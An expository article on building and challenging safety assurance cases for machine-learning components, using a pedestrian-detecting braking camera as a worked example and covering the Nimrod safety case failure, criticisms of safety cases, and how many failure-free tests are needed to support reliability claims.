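# Assurance Arguments and Evidence for Machine Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

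## Safety-critical systems and the difficulty with learned components

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, ventilators and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Before such a system enters service, its makers have to justify the belief that it is safe enough. In many industries they do so with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated environment. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case. Engineers developed this practice for machines and software that people design part by part, and it is poorly suited to the machine learning (ML) components they have more recently begun to install. An ML component, usually a neural network, is a part whose behaviour a computer has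 derived from data. Cars use ML components to recognise pedestrians, and aircraft can use them to detect other traffic.

Those methods have a strong record. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) cites a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. No system has zero risk. Engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. That level differs between a commercial aircraft and the same aircraft in military service.

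### The vocabulary, with a braking camera as the example

Suppose a neural network searches images from a car's forward-facing camera for pedestrians, and other software applies the brakes when the network reports one in the car's path. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. One hazard here is that the car doesn't slow down for a person on the road. Another is that it brakes hard when nobody is there and a lorry is following close behind.

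*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. Suppose the training images for a car's vision network included almost nobody in reflective clothing. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. If a road worker in a reflective jacket then steps out and the network registers an empty road, the car's state contains an error. The car fails if it drives on, but not if its radar detects the worker and it brakes. These labels depend on where one draws the system boundary. If the system is the network alone, registering an empty road is already a failure.

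Real cars do fail to detect people in such clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing the road and published the results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and a Mazda in 88 percent, and neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. A Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one. IIHS did not identify the errors or faults behind the failures, so the result does not show that a neural network was responsible. The systems are also improving. In tests by the American Automobile Association, reported in the AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, though the effects of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance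 to a complete loss of detection.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that a system built to that specification serves its purpose. For example, if a specification requires a camera to detect every adult at 20 metres but omits children, a camera that meets the requirement passes verification, but validation should reveal the omission.

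The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the designers intend the system, perhaps paved roads at up to 60 km/h, by day or under street lighting. (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, prefer "operational domain model", because they want a term for more than road vehicles.) Within the ODD some situations are far more common than others. The operational profile captures this: it is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use. From it follows the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from the profile. If P(x) is the probability of input x, and f(x) is 1 where the system fails and 0 where it succeeds, then

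pfd = Σ P(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x.

A pfd therefore depends on both the system and the profile. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 10 by night. If 5 percent of its encounters happen at night, its pfd is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.005. If the same camera is used where 20 percent of encounters happen at night, its pfd is about 0.02, four times as high.

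### From hazard analysis to evidence

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers assure a conventional computer-based system. They begin with hazard analysis. In HAZOP, a common technique, analysts ask what would happen if each output of the system were late, wrong or absent. They also have to look for accidents caused by bad interactions between parts that each work as intended. The designers then remove or mitigate each hazard. A mitigation can create new hazards, so the engineers repeat the analysis. For example, emergency braking mitigates the inattention of drivers but creates the risk of a collision from behind.

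Requirements follow from this and state what the system must bring about in the world. For example, a requirement might be that the car shall stop short of a pedestrian standing in its lane, at speeds up to 40 km/h. A specification then defines how the parts will behave to achieve that. It might require that the detector shall report any pedestrian within 20 metres and that full braking shall follow within half a second. The implementation is the hardware and code that carry out the specification.

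Evidence has to support each link in this chain. Engineers validate the requirements by showing that a system that met them would be safe in its environment. They then verify what Bloomfield and Rushby call intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the specification achieves the requirements, and correctness means that the implementation satisfies the specification. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation that no requirement called for, such as unused library functions, does no unacceptable harm.

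The check of intent for the braking car uses only school physics. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, the car covers 5.6 metres during the half-second delay. Slowing at 7 m/s² on a dry road, it needs another v²/2a = 8.8 metres to stop. The total is 14.4 metres, which is within 20. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the braking distance grows to 15.4 metres and the total to 21, so the specification no longer achieves the requirement. The engineer must demand earlier detection, lower the speed or take wet roads out of the ODD. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is typical. The engineer combines a property of the parts with an assumption about the environment to derive a property of the whole car, which holds in every case the assumption covers. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that such assumptions are often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the entire engineering effort.

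Industrial practice adds more steps to this core. The National Academies list eight, from hazard analysis and risk assessment through design, verification and validation to maintenance and certification. The safety case explains why each property holds, using claims, argument and evidence. Its notations also let a reviewer record specific doubts.

Engineers have three strategies for making the claims true. Bloomfield and Rushby explain them with a model in which a system is in one of four states: OK, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. Fault avoidance uses rigorous design and checking to keep the system in the OK state. Fault tolerance returns it from error to OK before anything goes wrong outside the system, as the radar did for the road worker. Failure management aims to make any remaining failures safe, for example by halting a faulty train, and provides a way to recover.

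Makers of aircraft and similar systems rely primarily on fault avoidance and use fault tolerance mainly against hardware failures. They have little choice, because no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate on its own that a system meets the very low failure rates required. They also need independent grounds to believe that faults are absent, which they get from understanding the design.

### What goes missing when behaviour is learned

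A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures the network's mistakes on labelled examples. For the camera, each example is a photograph in which a person has drawn a box around every pedestrian. The network learns to detect pedestrians from these examples, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

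The training examples thus serve largely as the specification of a learned component, and the National Academies state outright that they are the specification. This specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every image. Safety then depends on the hope that, for an image between two training images, the network will give an answer between the two correct ones. The specification can also contain mistakes, because annotators forget or misplace bounding boxes, and it can specify the wrong thing. Researchers found that one network trained to tell bears from dogs satisfied its examples while using snow in the background as key evidence for a bear. An algorithm that minimises average loss will also give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, which matters for safety because dangerous cases tend to be rare.

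To assess correctness and innocuity, a reviewer must be able to compare parts of the implementation with the requirements. In conventional braking software, the reviewer can point to the lines that compute stopping distance and the requirement they serve, and can question any line that serves none. In a neural network, no weight corresponds to "report pedestrians at 20 metres". Every weight may contribute to that behaviour and to thousands of others, so the reviewer cannot separate the parts that implement the requirements from the rest.

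The output of a learned component can also change abruptly when its input barely changes. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that assigns an object in one video frame an 83 percent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the network assigns that object a 26 percent probability of being a pedestrian and a 67 percent probability of being a road sign. Attackers can cause such changes deliberately. In a well-known demonstration, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a school bus made the network AlexNet classify it as an ostrich. In the stopping-distance calculation, by contrast, a slightly wetter road means a slightly longer distance, so an engineer who has checked two nearby cases knows a good deal about the cases between them.

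Unstable labels contributed to a death in Arizona on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman walking with a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car then classified her variously as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never determined where she was heading. They fault the car's crude method of combining its sensors. Makers have since improved on it, but Bloomfield and Rushby add that no one knows how to provide assurance for the newer methods either.

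The remaining difficulty is retraining. When engineers change a module of conventional software, they can trace which requirements it serves and repeat the checks that the change affects. They also isolate critical modules from the rest. Retraining a neural network, however, can change all its weights at once. A network that has learned to detect reflective jackets may have become worse at detecting children beside parked cars, and comparing the old and new weights would not reveal this. Strictly, the old test results apply only to the old network. Yet developers cannot just freeze the network, because new kinds of vehicle and clothing keep appearing on the roads. The National Academies conclude that systems in such open environments need a continuing loop of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining.

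### The semantic gap

Even a perfectly trained component may not do what people want, because its training examples may not express what they want. Burton and colleagues use "semantic gap" for the difference between the intended functionality, which is partly implicit and ambiguous, and the explicitly specified functionality. For example, "brake for pedestrians" leaves unclear whether a car should brake for a person in a wheelchair, a cyclist who has dismounted, or a life-size figure on the back of a bus. The older definitions by Avižienis and colleagues already allowed for this problem, since they count it as a failure when a system follows a specification that inadequately describes its function.

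Burton and colleagues trace the gap between a system's intended and specified behaviour to three causes. The environment is too complex and changeable to describe in full. The system is itself complex and can change through its interactions with the environment. And people hand over decisions that used to rest on human interpretation and ethical judgement, so someone must now specify what a driver would simply have understood. Machine learning can learn from examples what no one can write down, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because engineers who no longer have to derive a complete specification must instead demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intent. The remedies they describe reduce the demands on the learned component. Developers confine the car to mapped districts or certain stretches of highway, restrict the component to a narrow task,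 or add independent sensors to check it. These measures limit what the car can do or require extra parts.

The National Academies recommend a development process that also aims to make intent explicit. Designers divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. They set the required accuracy and the training data for each scenario, so that training cannot sacrifice accuracy in a rare scenario to improve it in a common one. A separate team collects the test data. The committee acknowledges that part of the case still rests on the assumption that the data vary in all the ways future surprises will, which nobody can check before deployment. It judged that, as of the end of 2024, ML components fell short of safety-critical standards.

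The National Academies contrast the best accuracy they cite on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, with the error rate that critical systems commonly require. The accuracy is 97.0 percent, and the required rate is one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, since a car sees the same pedestrian in many frames. If misses in successive frames were independent, six in a row at 3 percent each would be rarer than one in a billion, but they are not independent, because the next frame shows the same person in the same jacket and light.

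### Black, white and gray boxes

How much an assessor can conclude from tests depends on what else the assessor knows about the system. In black-box assessment, the assessor chooses inputs, runs the system and examines the outputs. In white-box assessment, the assessor also has full access to the system's internals. For a neural network, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that means access to the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the network computes for a given input) and the gradients (how the output responds to small changes), as well as the ability to train the network further. Gray-box access is partial, for example to some activations but not the weights.

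Definitions of gray-box and white-box access vary. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, the gray-box investigator has operating logs and configuration records but nothing from inside the model. That paper includes the training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically excluding the training data. This omission is serious for a learned component because the data specify its behavior.

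For safety arguments, it is more useful to define gray-box methods by what the tester knows. A gray-box method combines testing with partial knowledge of a system's structure, components or internal states. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) formalizes such knowledge as an assumption, defined as the set of systems that satisfy it. Tests alone cannot rule out any system that could have produced the observed outputs, but an assumption can rule out some of them. For example, if the tester knows that a component is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, one correct response to an image shows that the component will always respond correctly to that image. A component with random behaviour might fail on the second try. The conclusion is supported only if the assumption is true, so a safety case has to justify the assumption as carefully as it reports the tests.

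By this definition, a network may still be a gray box to someone who has all its weights. That person can calculate the exact output for any image and trace every multiplication, but the braking argument depends on a claim about all the images in the ODD, stated in terms of pedestrians and distances, and the weights do not provide one. The National Academies report that engineers can see that a network extracts informative features from images but struggle to determine where each feature begins and ends, so they cannot inspect the internals for gaps in coverage. In a 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts but consider it still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. Knowing that a cluster has responded to pedestrians in every image a researcher has tried is useful, but it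 does not establish that the cluster will respond to pedestrians in new images.

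## How an assurance argument is built and challenged

Test results and facts about a network's internals support a safety claim only through an argument that connects them to it. The UK formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, when a "structured safety case" had to explain how the design, the checks and the tests combine to make a system safe. In the 1990s engineers began to organise the argument around claims and to draw it as a diagram. Nuclear power played a part in this too, through Robin Bloomfield's work for the British state electricity company on how to assess software that would protect a reactor at Sizewell, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recall in *Confidence in Assurance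 2.0 Cases*.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) both date from the 1990s and remain in use. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes GSN as the most used graphical notation. A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top. Rectangles hold goals, which is GSN's word for claims. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a goal follows from the goals beneath it, and circles hold solutions, which point to evidence. Black-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and white-headed arrows lead to context, such as a definition of the ODD. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a branch that is not yet developed.

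CAE expresses the same content as claims, arguments and evidence. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a recent CAE framework for general-purpose AI systems in which evidence sits directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reader of that diagram can see what the developers measured but not why those measurements would establish the claim.

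### A small argument for the braking camera

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its braking camera detects pedestrians well enough for an ODD of paved roads, by day or under street lighting. The figures in this example are invented. Bloomfield and Rushby restrict the steps of an argument to five kinds, the CAE blocks. Each step may need a side-claim, an extra statement that must be true for the step to work.

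The argument begins with concretion, the block that replaces a vague claim with a precise one, because nobody can test whether a camera detects pedestrians "well enough". The precise claim is that the camera misses a pedestrian at 20 metres in at most one encounter in 1,000. The side-claim is that a camera with this miss rate meets the car's safety requirements, and that "pedestrian" covers everyone the car should stop for, including people in wheelchairs.

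The camera performs worse at night, so the engineers next use calculation, which derives a number in the parent claim from numbers in the subclaims. They claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 2,000 by day and at most 1 in 100 at night. The side-claim is that at most 5 percent of encounters happen at night. The overall miss rate is then at most 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000975, just under 1 in 1,000.

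They split the night claim by decomposition, which divides a claim about a whole into claims about its parts. The parts here are adults on foot, children on foot, and people using or pushing something with wheels. If the camera misses at most 1 in 100 pedestrians in each group, it misses at most 1 in 100 overall, whatever the size of the groups. The side-claim is that every pedestrian belongs to exactly one group.

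No one can observe every future encounter with an adult at night, so the engineers use substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that can stand in for it. The new claim is that the network missed 8 adults in 2,000 recorded encounters. A network with a true miss rate of 1 in 100 would miss 20 on average, and would miss 8 or fewer in only about one such test in 500. The side-claim is that the cars will carry the same camera and the same version of the network, and that the recordings are a random sample of the encounters the cars will have at night.

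Evidence incorporation completes this branch by tying the claim about 8 misses to the test report. Its side-claim is that the people who labelled the recordings marked every adult, since an unmarked adult could hide a miss. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing a substitution block above evidence incorporation wherever evidence enters an argument. Evidence incorporation establishes "something measured", and the substitution turns that into "something useful". The daytime claim and the other two groups need their own branches, and in GSN each would be marked with a hollow diamond until it had one.

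### Deductive steps, inductive steps and Assurance 2.0

A step is deductive if true subclaims guarantee that the parent claim is true, and inductive if they only make it more likely. The calculation and the decomposition above are deductive only because of their side-claims. Without the limit on night-time encounters, good day and night figures would make a good overall figure more likely but not guarantee it. The substitution is inductive even with its side-claim, because a poor network can do well in a test by chance.

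Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many steps in current assurance cases are inductive. In their stricter method, Assurance 2.0, steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They want this because subclaims that do not guarantee the parent claim leave a gap in the argument, which may hide a safety flaw. During development, engineers can fill such a gap with a side-claim that reads "something missing here". Because that claim has no support, it reminds them that the work is unfinished. Once every step is deductive, the remaining doubts must concern either the evidence or the justification for a particular step, so reviewers know where to look.

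Software can check that such an argument has a single top claim, that everything connects to it, and that every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption, a reference to another argument or a doubt that someone has explicitly accepted. It can't check whether the recordings are a random sample. For that, people have to judge whether belief in the argument is indefeasible, a term Bloomfield and Rushby borrow from the theory of knowledge. Belief in a claim is indefeasible when people have searched for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

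A defeater is a specific doubt about an assurance argument. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis and want engineers to record each defeater and its resolution in the assurance case.

Weighing the evidence helps to find undercutting defeaters. The useful comparison is between how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and how likely it would be if c were false. One measure they discuss is

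(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

If engineers think the good night-time result had a probability of 0.9 if the claim about adults at night is true and 0.1 if it is false, the result's weight is the difference, 0.8. A good result by daylight might have a probability of 0.9 in either case, which gives it a weight of zero. Weighing evidence this way is useful because engineers have to ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements and think that "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough.

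Now suppose a reviewer notices that the engineers tested version 6 of the network on the 2,000 recordings but have since retrained it, and that the cars will carry the retrained version 7. This is an undercutting defeater because the test report does not cover version 7, although version 7 may be excellent. The repair takes little work. The engineers run version 7 on the stored recordings, find 9 misses and replace the report.

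People are more likely to find a rebutting defeater if they want to find one. Assurance 2.0 therefore includes counter-cases, which are assurance cases for the opposite of the top claim. A second team tries to show that the camera does not detect pedestrians well enough. Its members place dummies in reflective jackets on a test track at night, and the camera misses 40 of 50. If 2 percent of the adults whom cars meet at night wear such jackets, missing them at this rate gives an overall miss rate of at least 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6 percent, and the claim of at most 1 in 100 is false. The team also discovers that the recordings were never a random sample and did not reveal the problem because the test drivers went home at ten in the evening, before the road crews started work.

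Narrowing the ODD will not help, because the car can't avoid people in reflective jackets if it can't detect them. The engineers have to add night-shift images and retrain the network. They then make new recordings throughout the night and repeat every test, including the daytime ones, because the network has changed. If the new version misses 7 adults in 2,000 encounters and 2 of the 50 dummies, the new results support the claim again.

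Another reviewer might ask about people in carnival costumes. If they account for one in every 100,000 encounters, even a camera that missed them all would add only 0.001 percentage points to the miss rate. The engineers can accept this as a residual doubt, meaning one they have examined, judged too small to change the decision, and written into the case.

Some engineers organise the whole case around doubt. In eliminative argumentation, a notation that Goodenough and colleagues published in 2015, confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. A later extension to GSN lets a reviewer draw a challenge to any part of the argument and mark that part as defeated.

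All of these methods depend on someone thinking of the right doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about conventional systems and assume that the developers understand almost completely how their system works. The team in the example found the weakness involving jackets because somebody thought of jackets. Nothing in the network's weights would have led them to it, and it is hard to see how they could be confident that no similar weakness remains.

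### A safety case that failed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed and reached a duct carrying very hot air through the lower fuselage. The Nimrod had a safety case, as UK regulations had required of military aircraft since 2002. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that a competent one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

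BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. It left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was among them. At the handover meetings, it gave the impression that the task was complete. The project team at the Ministry of Defence then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Review blames a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

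A structural check of the argument would have caught some of this. An open hazard is a branch with nothing at its end, and software can find such branches in seconds. But the check would have passed the branch rated "Tolerable", because the rating closed it with a false claim. Only someone who knew the aircraft and asked for the evidence could have objected. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, noted that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the case, and that very few knew of it.

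Haddon-Cave's inquiry found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Outside consultants wrote long documents to satisfy a rule, and auditors checked the process but ignored the substance. Diagrams did not prevent these faults. He had seen GSN charts that were yards long, and he repeated a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that complex coloured graphics can dazzle readers into overconfidence. He still considered safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted the armed services to write short cases themselves, with help from operators and maintainers, and to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. However, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for air systems, *MASSC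 Issue 3*, includes a chapter on pitfalls that draws on lessons from the Nimrod.

### Confirmation bias and the evidence that cases work

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in the slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that regulators should not base certification on an argument for safety. She says it is always possible to produce evidence that something is safe, whether it is or not. Because of confirmation bias, people whose goal is to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that agrees with them and interpret the rest to fit. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective, and that most of those she has seen in the literature are incorrect.

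Leveson wants engineers to search for ways the system could become unsafe. Her technique, STPA, starts from a model of what controls what in the system. Analysts identify the constraints each controller must enforce, then look for scenarios that would violate them. When a team applied STPA to a US missile defence system, they found so many routes to an accidental launch that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. This is good evidence that STPA can find hazards, but weaker evidence against safety cases, because engineers could base a decomposition step on the hazards it finds.

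Her slides also state that the Nimrod investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. That overstates the investigation's findings. Haddon-Cave blamed the safety case, which failed to identify the danger, but also blamed three decades of design flaws and a period of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry.

Leveson made related points in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Peter Wilkinson, a former regulator who helped to develop the UK's safety case regime for offshore oil and gas, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011). He objects that she gave no source for her statement that offshore oil production and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. The British statistics he offers in reply begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so they can't be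 used to compare safety before and after its introduction. He largely agrees with her about confirmation bias, and his remedy is a well-paid and capable regulator who challenges each case rigorously. He also points out that prescriptive rules have the same weakness, since they imply that whoever follows them will be safe.

Other engineers doubt that the bias is so serious. Peter Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, asked why civil aircraft assessors do not suffer from it too. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message on the same list, similarly reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to assessors in aviation and in safety-case industries. These are experienced people's impressions, and nobody counted missed flaws. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*,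 disagrees, citing research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but they call the criticism about confirmation bias credible.

The best-known study of the UK regime is a literature review that the consultancy Vectra completed in 2003. Wilkinson quotes its finding of "good support" for the view that the safety case regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Views on safety culture were mixed. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and people who have spent years on a safety case may overestimate its value.

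Accident statistics are unlikely to provide better evidence. Wilkinson explains that major accidents are rare and that the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from other changes in an industry. It would be more practical to plant known flaws in realistic cases, give the cases to groups of reviewers who use different methods, and count how many flaws each group finds. Habli and colleagues consider it an open question whether most safety activities work at all, so the evidence for alternatives to safety cases is not obviously stronger.

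### Catalogues of defeaters and automated review

Recent research tries to make finding flaws less dependent on one reviewer's patience. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers first have to extract the argument from this material, and they may check its presentation more than its reasoning.

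A resolved defeater is of little use later if nobody wrote down why it mattered. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. It turns these into a standard card that records who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerned, where it applies, what the engineers did about it, what risk remains and when to review it again. In the reflective jackets example, the card could list each retraining as a reason to repeat the track test. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two case studies and published a collection for reuse. They have not yet tested them with users, so it is unknown whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws or find them sooner.

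Other researchers use language models to propose defeaters. Viger and colleagues did this for two industrial assurance cases, one with 317 nodes for adaptive cruise control in cars and one with 506 nodes for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines how far human reviewers agreed when they judged the quality of 171 of these defeaters, and then adds an automated assessment. The reviewers' agreement matters because software that imitates human ratings can be no more reliable than the ratings. The study can show whether the proposed defeaters are good, but not how many serious ones the model missed, which is the greater danger in a safety case.

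Yu and colleagues had language models do the whole review. They wrote established review criteria as formal rules, built prompts from the rules and asked four models to review GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest and GPT-4.1 second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented some and often wrote comments too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. All four models were available by spring 2025, and current ones may well do better. The scoring is a more lasting problem, because a coherent, informative review can still miss a false side-claim on which the case depends.

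## What failure-free testing can show

The night-time branch of the braking argument rested on a test in which the camera missed 8 adults in 2,000 encounters. According to Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), assessors usually require a test with no failures for a safety-critical system. A short calculation gives the number of failure-free tests needed to support a claim. This number is manageable for modest claims but impractically large for those that aircraft makers have to justify.

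### The zero-failure formula

Suppose the camera has a pfd of p, and engineers test it on n encounters that they draw independently from the operational profile. It handles each one correctly with probability 1 − p, so it passes the whole test with probability (1 − p)^n. A camera with a higher pfd is less likely to pass. Engineers who want confidence C that the pfd is at most p therefore choose n so that

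(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and C = 99 percent, n is −4.6052 / −0.0010005, or 4,603 encounters. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 4.6/p at 99 percent confidence and 3/p at 95 percent. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent therefore takes about 50 percent more tests, but every tenfold reduction in the pfd takes ten times as many.

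| Claimed pfd | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Length of the 99% test at one encounter a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 9 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

As Salako and Zhao explain, the classical 99 percent statement limits the chance that a system with too high a pfd passes every test, but it does not give the probability that this particular camera meets its target. If a maker submitted 1,000 cameras that all had a pfd just above 0.001, about ten would pass, and all ten would be too unreliable. To get a probability for one camera, the assessor has to start from a prior belief about it.

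The test also rejects some good cameras. One with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 4,603 encounters. For a 95 percent chance of passing, a camera needs a pfd of about 1 in 90,000. Engineers can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, which raises the number of tests to about 6,600. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed in the presence of failures "astronomical", which is an overstatement when there is only one failure. But a failure in a critical system usually exposes a fault that the engineers will want to repair, and the tests they have already run will have been on the unrepaired system.

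### Where the targets come from

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, covers failure conditions that would normally destroy an aircraft and kill several people. Such a condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

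Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, explains how regulators arrived at that figure. Aircraft system problems caused about 10 percent of serious accidents, and it seemed reasonable to hold new designs to one such accident per 10 million flight hours. Checking that total requires analysing all the aircraft's systems together, so the guidance assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could bring it down. Dividing the total among them limits each to one accident per billion flight hours, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. European regulators plan to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

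Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a failure with this probability has about a one in ten chance of happening at least once. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, they do not consider the requirement excessive. The civil figure excluded software faults, but they reject this exemption, arguing that if engineers put numbers on every other risk, they should put them on software too.

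The natural benchmark for cars is the human driver. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimated a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in its November 2026 release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Bloomfield and Rushby first consider a target of one death per billion miles, about ten times better. But they quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. Public opinion might therefore require cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At 30 miles per hour, that means between 3 deaths per billion hours and 3 per 10 billion, about as strict as the aviation target.

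These are targets for whole vehicles, but they constrain the components. Suppose a car meets a person in its path once every 100,000 miles, and the person dies whenever the camera fails to detect them. With a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the camera's failures would cause one death per 100 million miles, which is about the rate for human drivers across all kinds of crashes. The figures are invented, but they show why the camera needs a much lower pfd or a second sensor as backup.

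### What a long run without failure predicts

Littlewood and Strigini ask how much a period without failures reveals about the future. Assume that a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). An assessor starts with no preference among the possible rates and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without failing. High rates now look less plausible, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed by now. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over that density gives

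P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a given time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50 percent chance of completing another 1,000 without failure and about a 9 percent chance of completing another 10,000. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that this would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running continuously.

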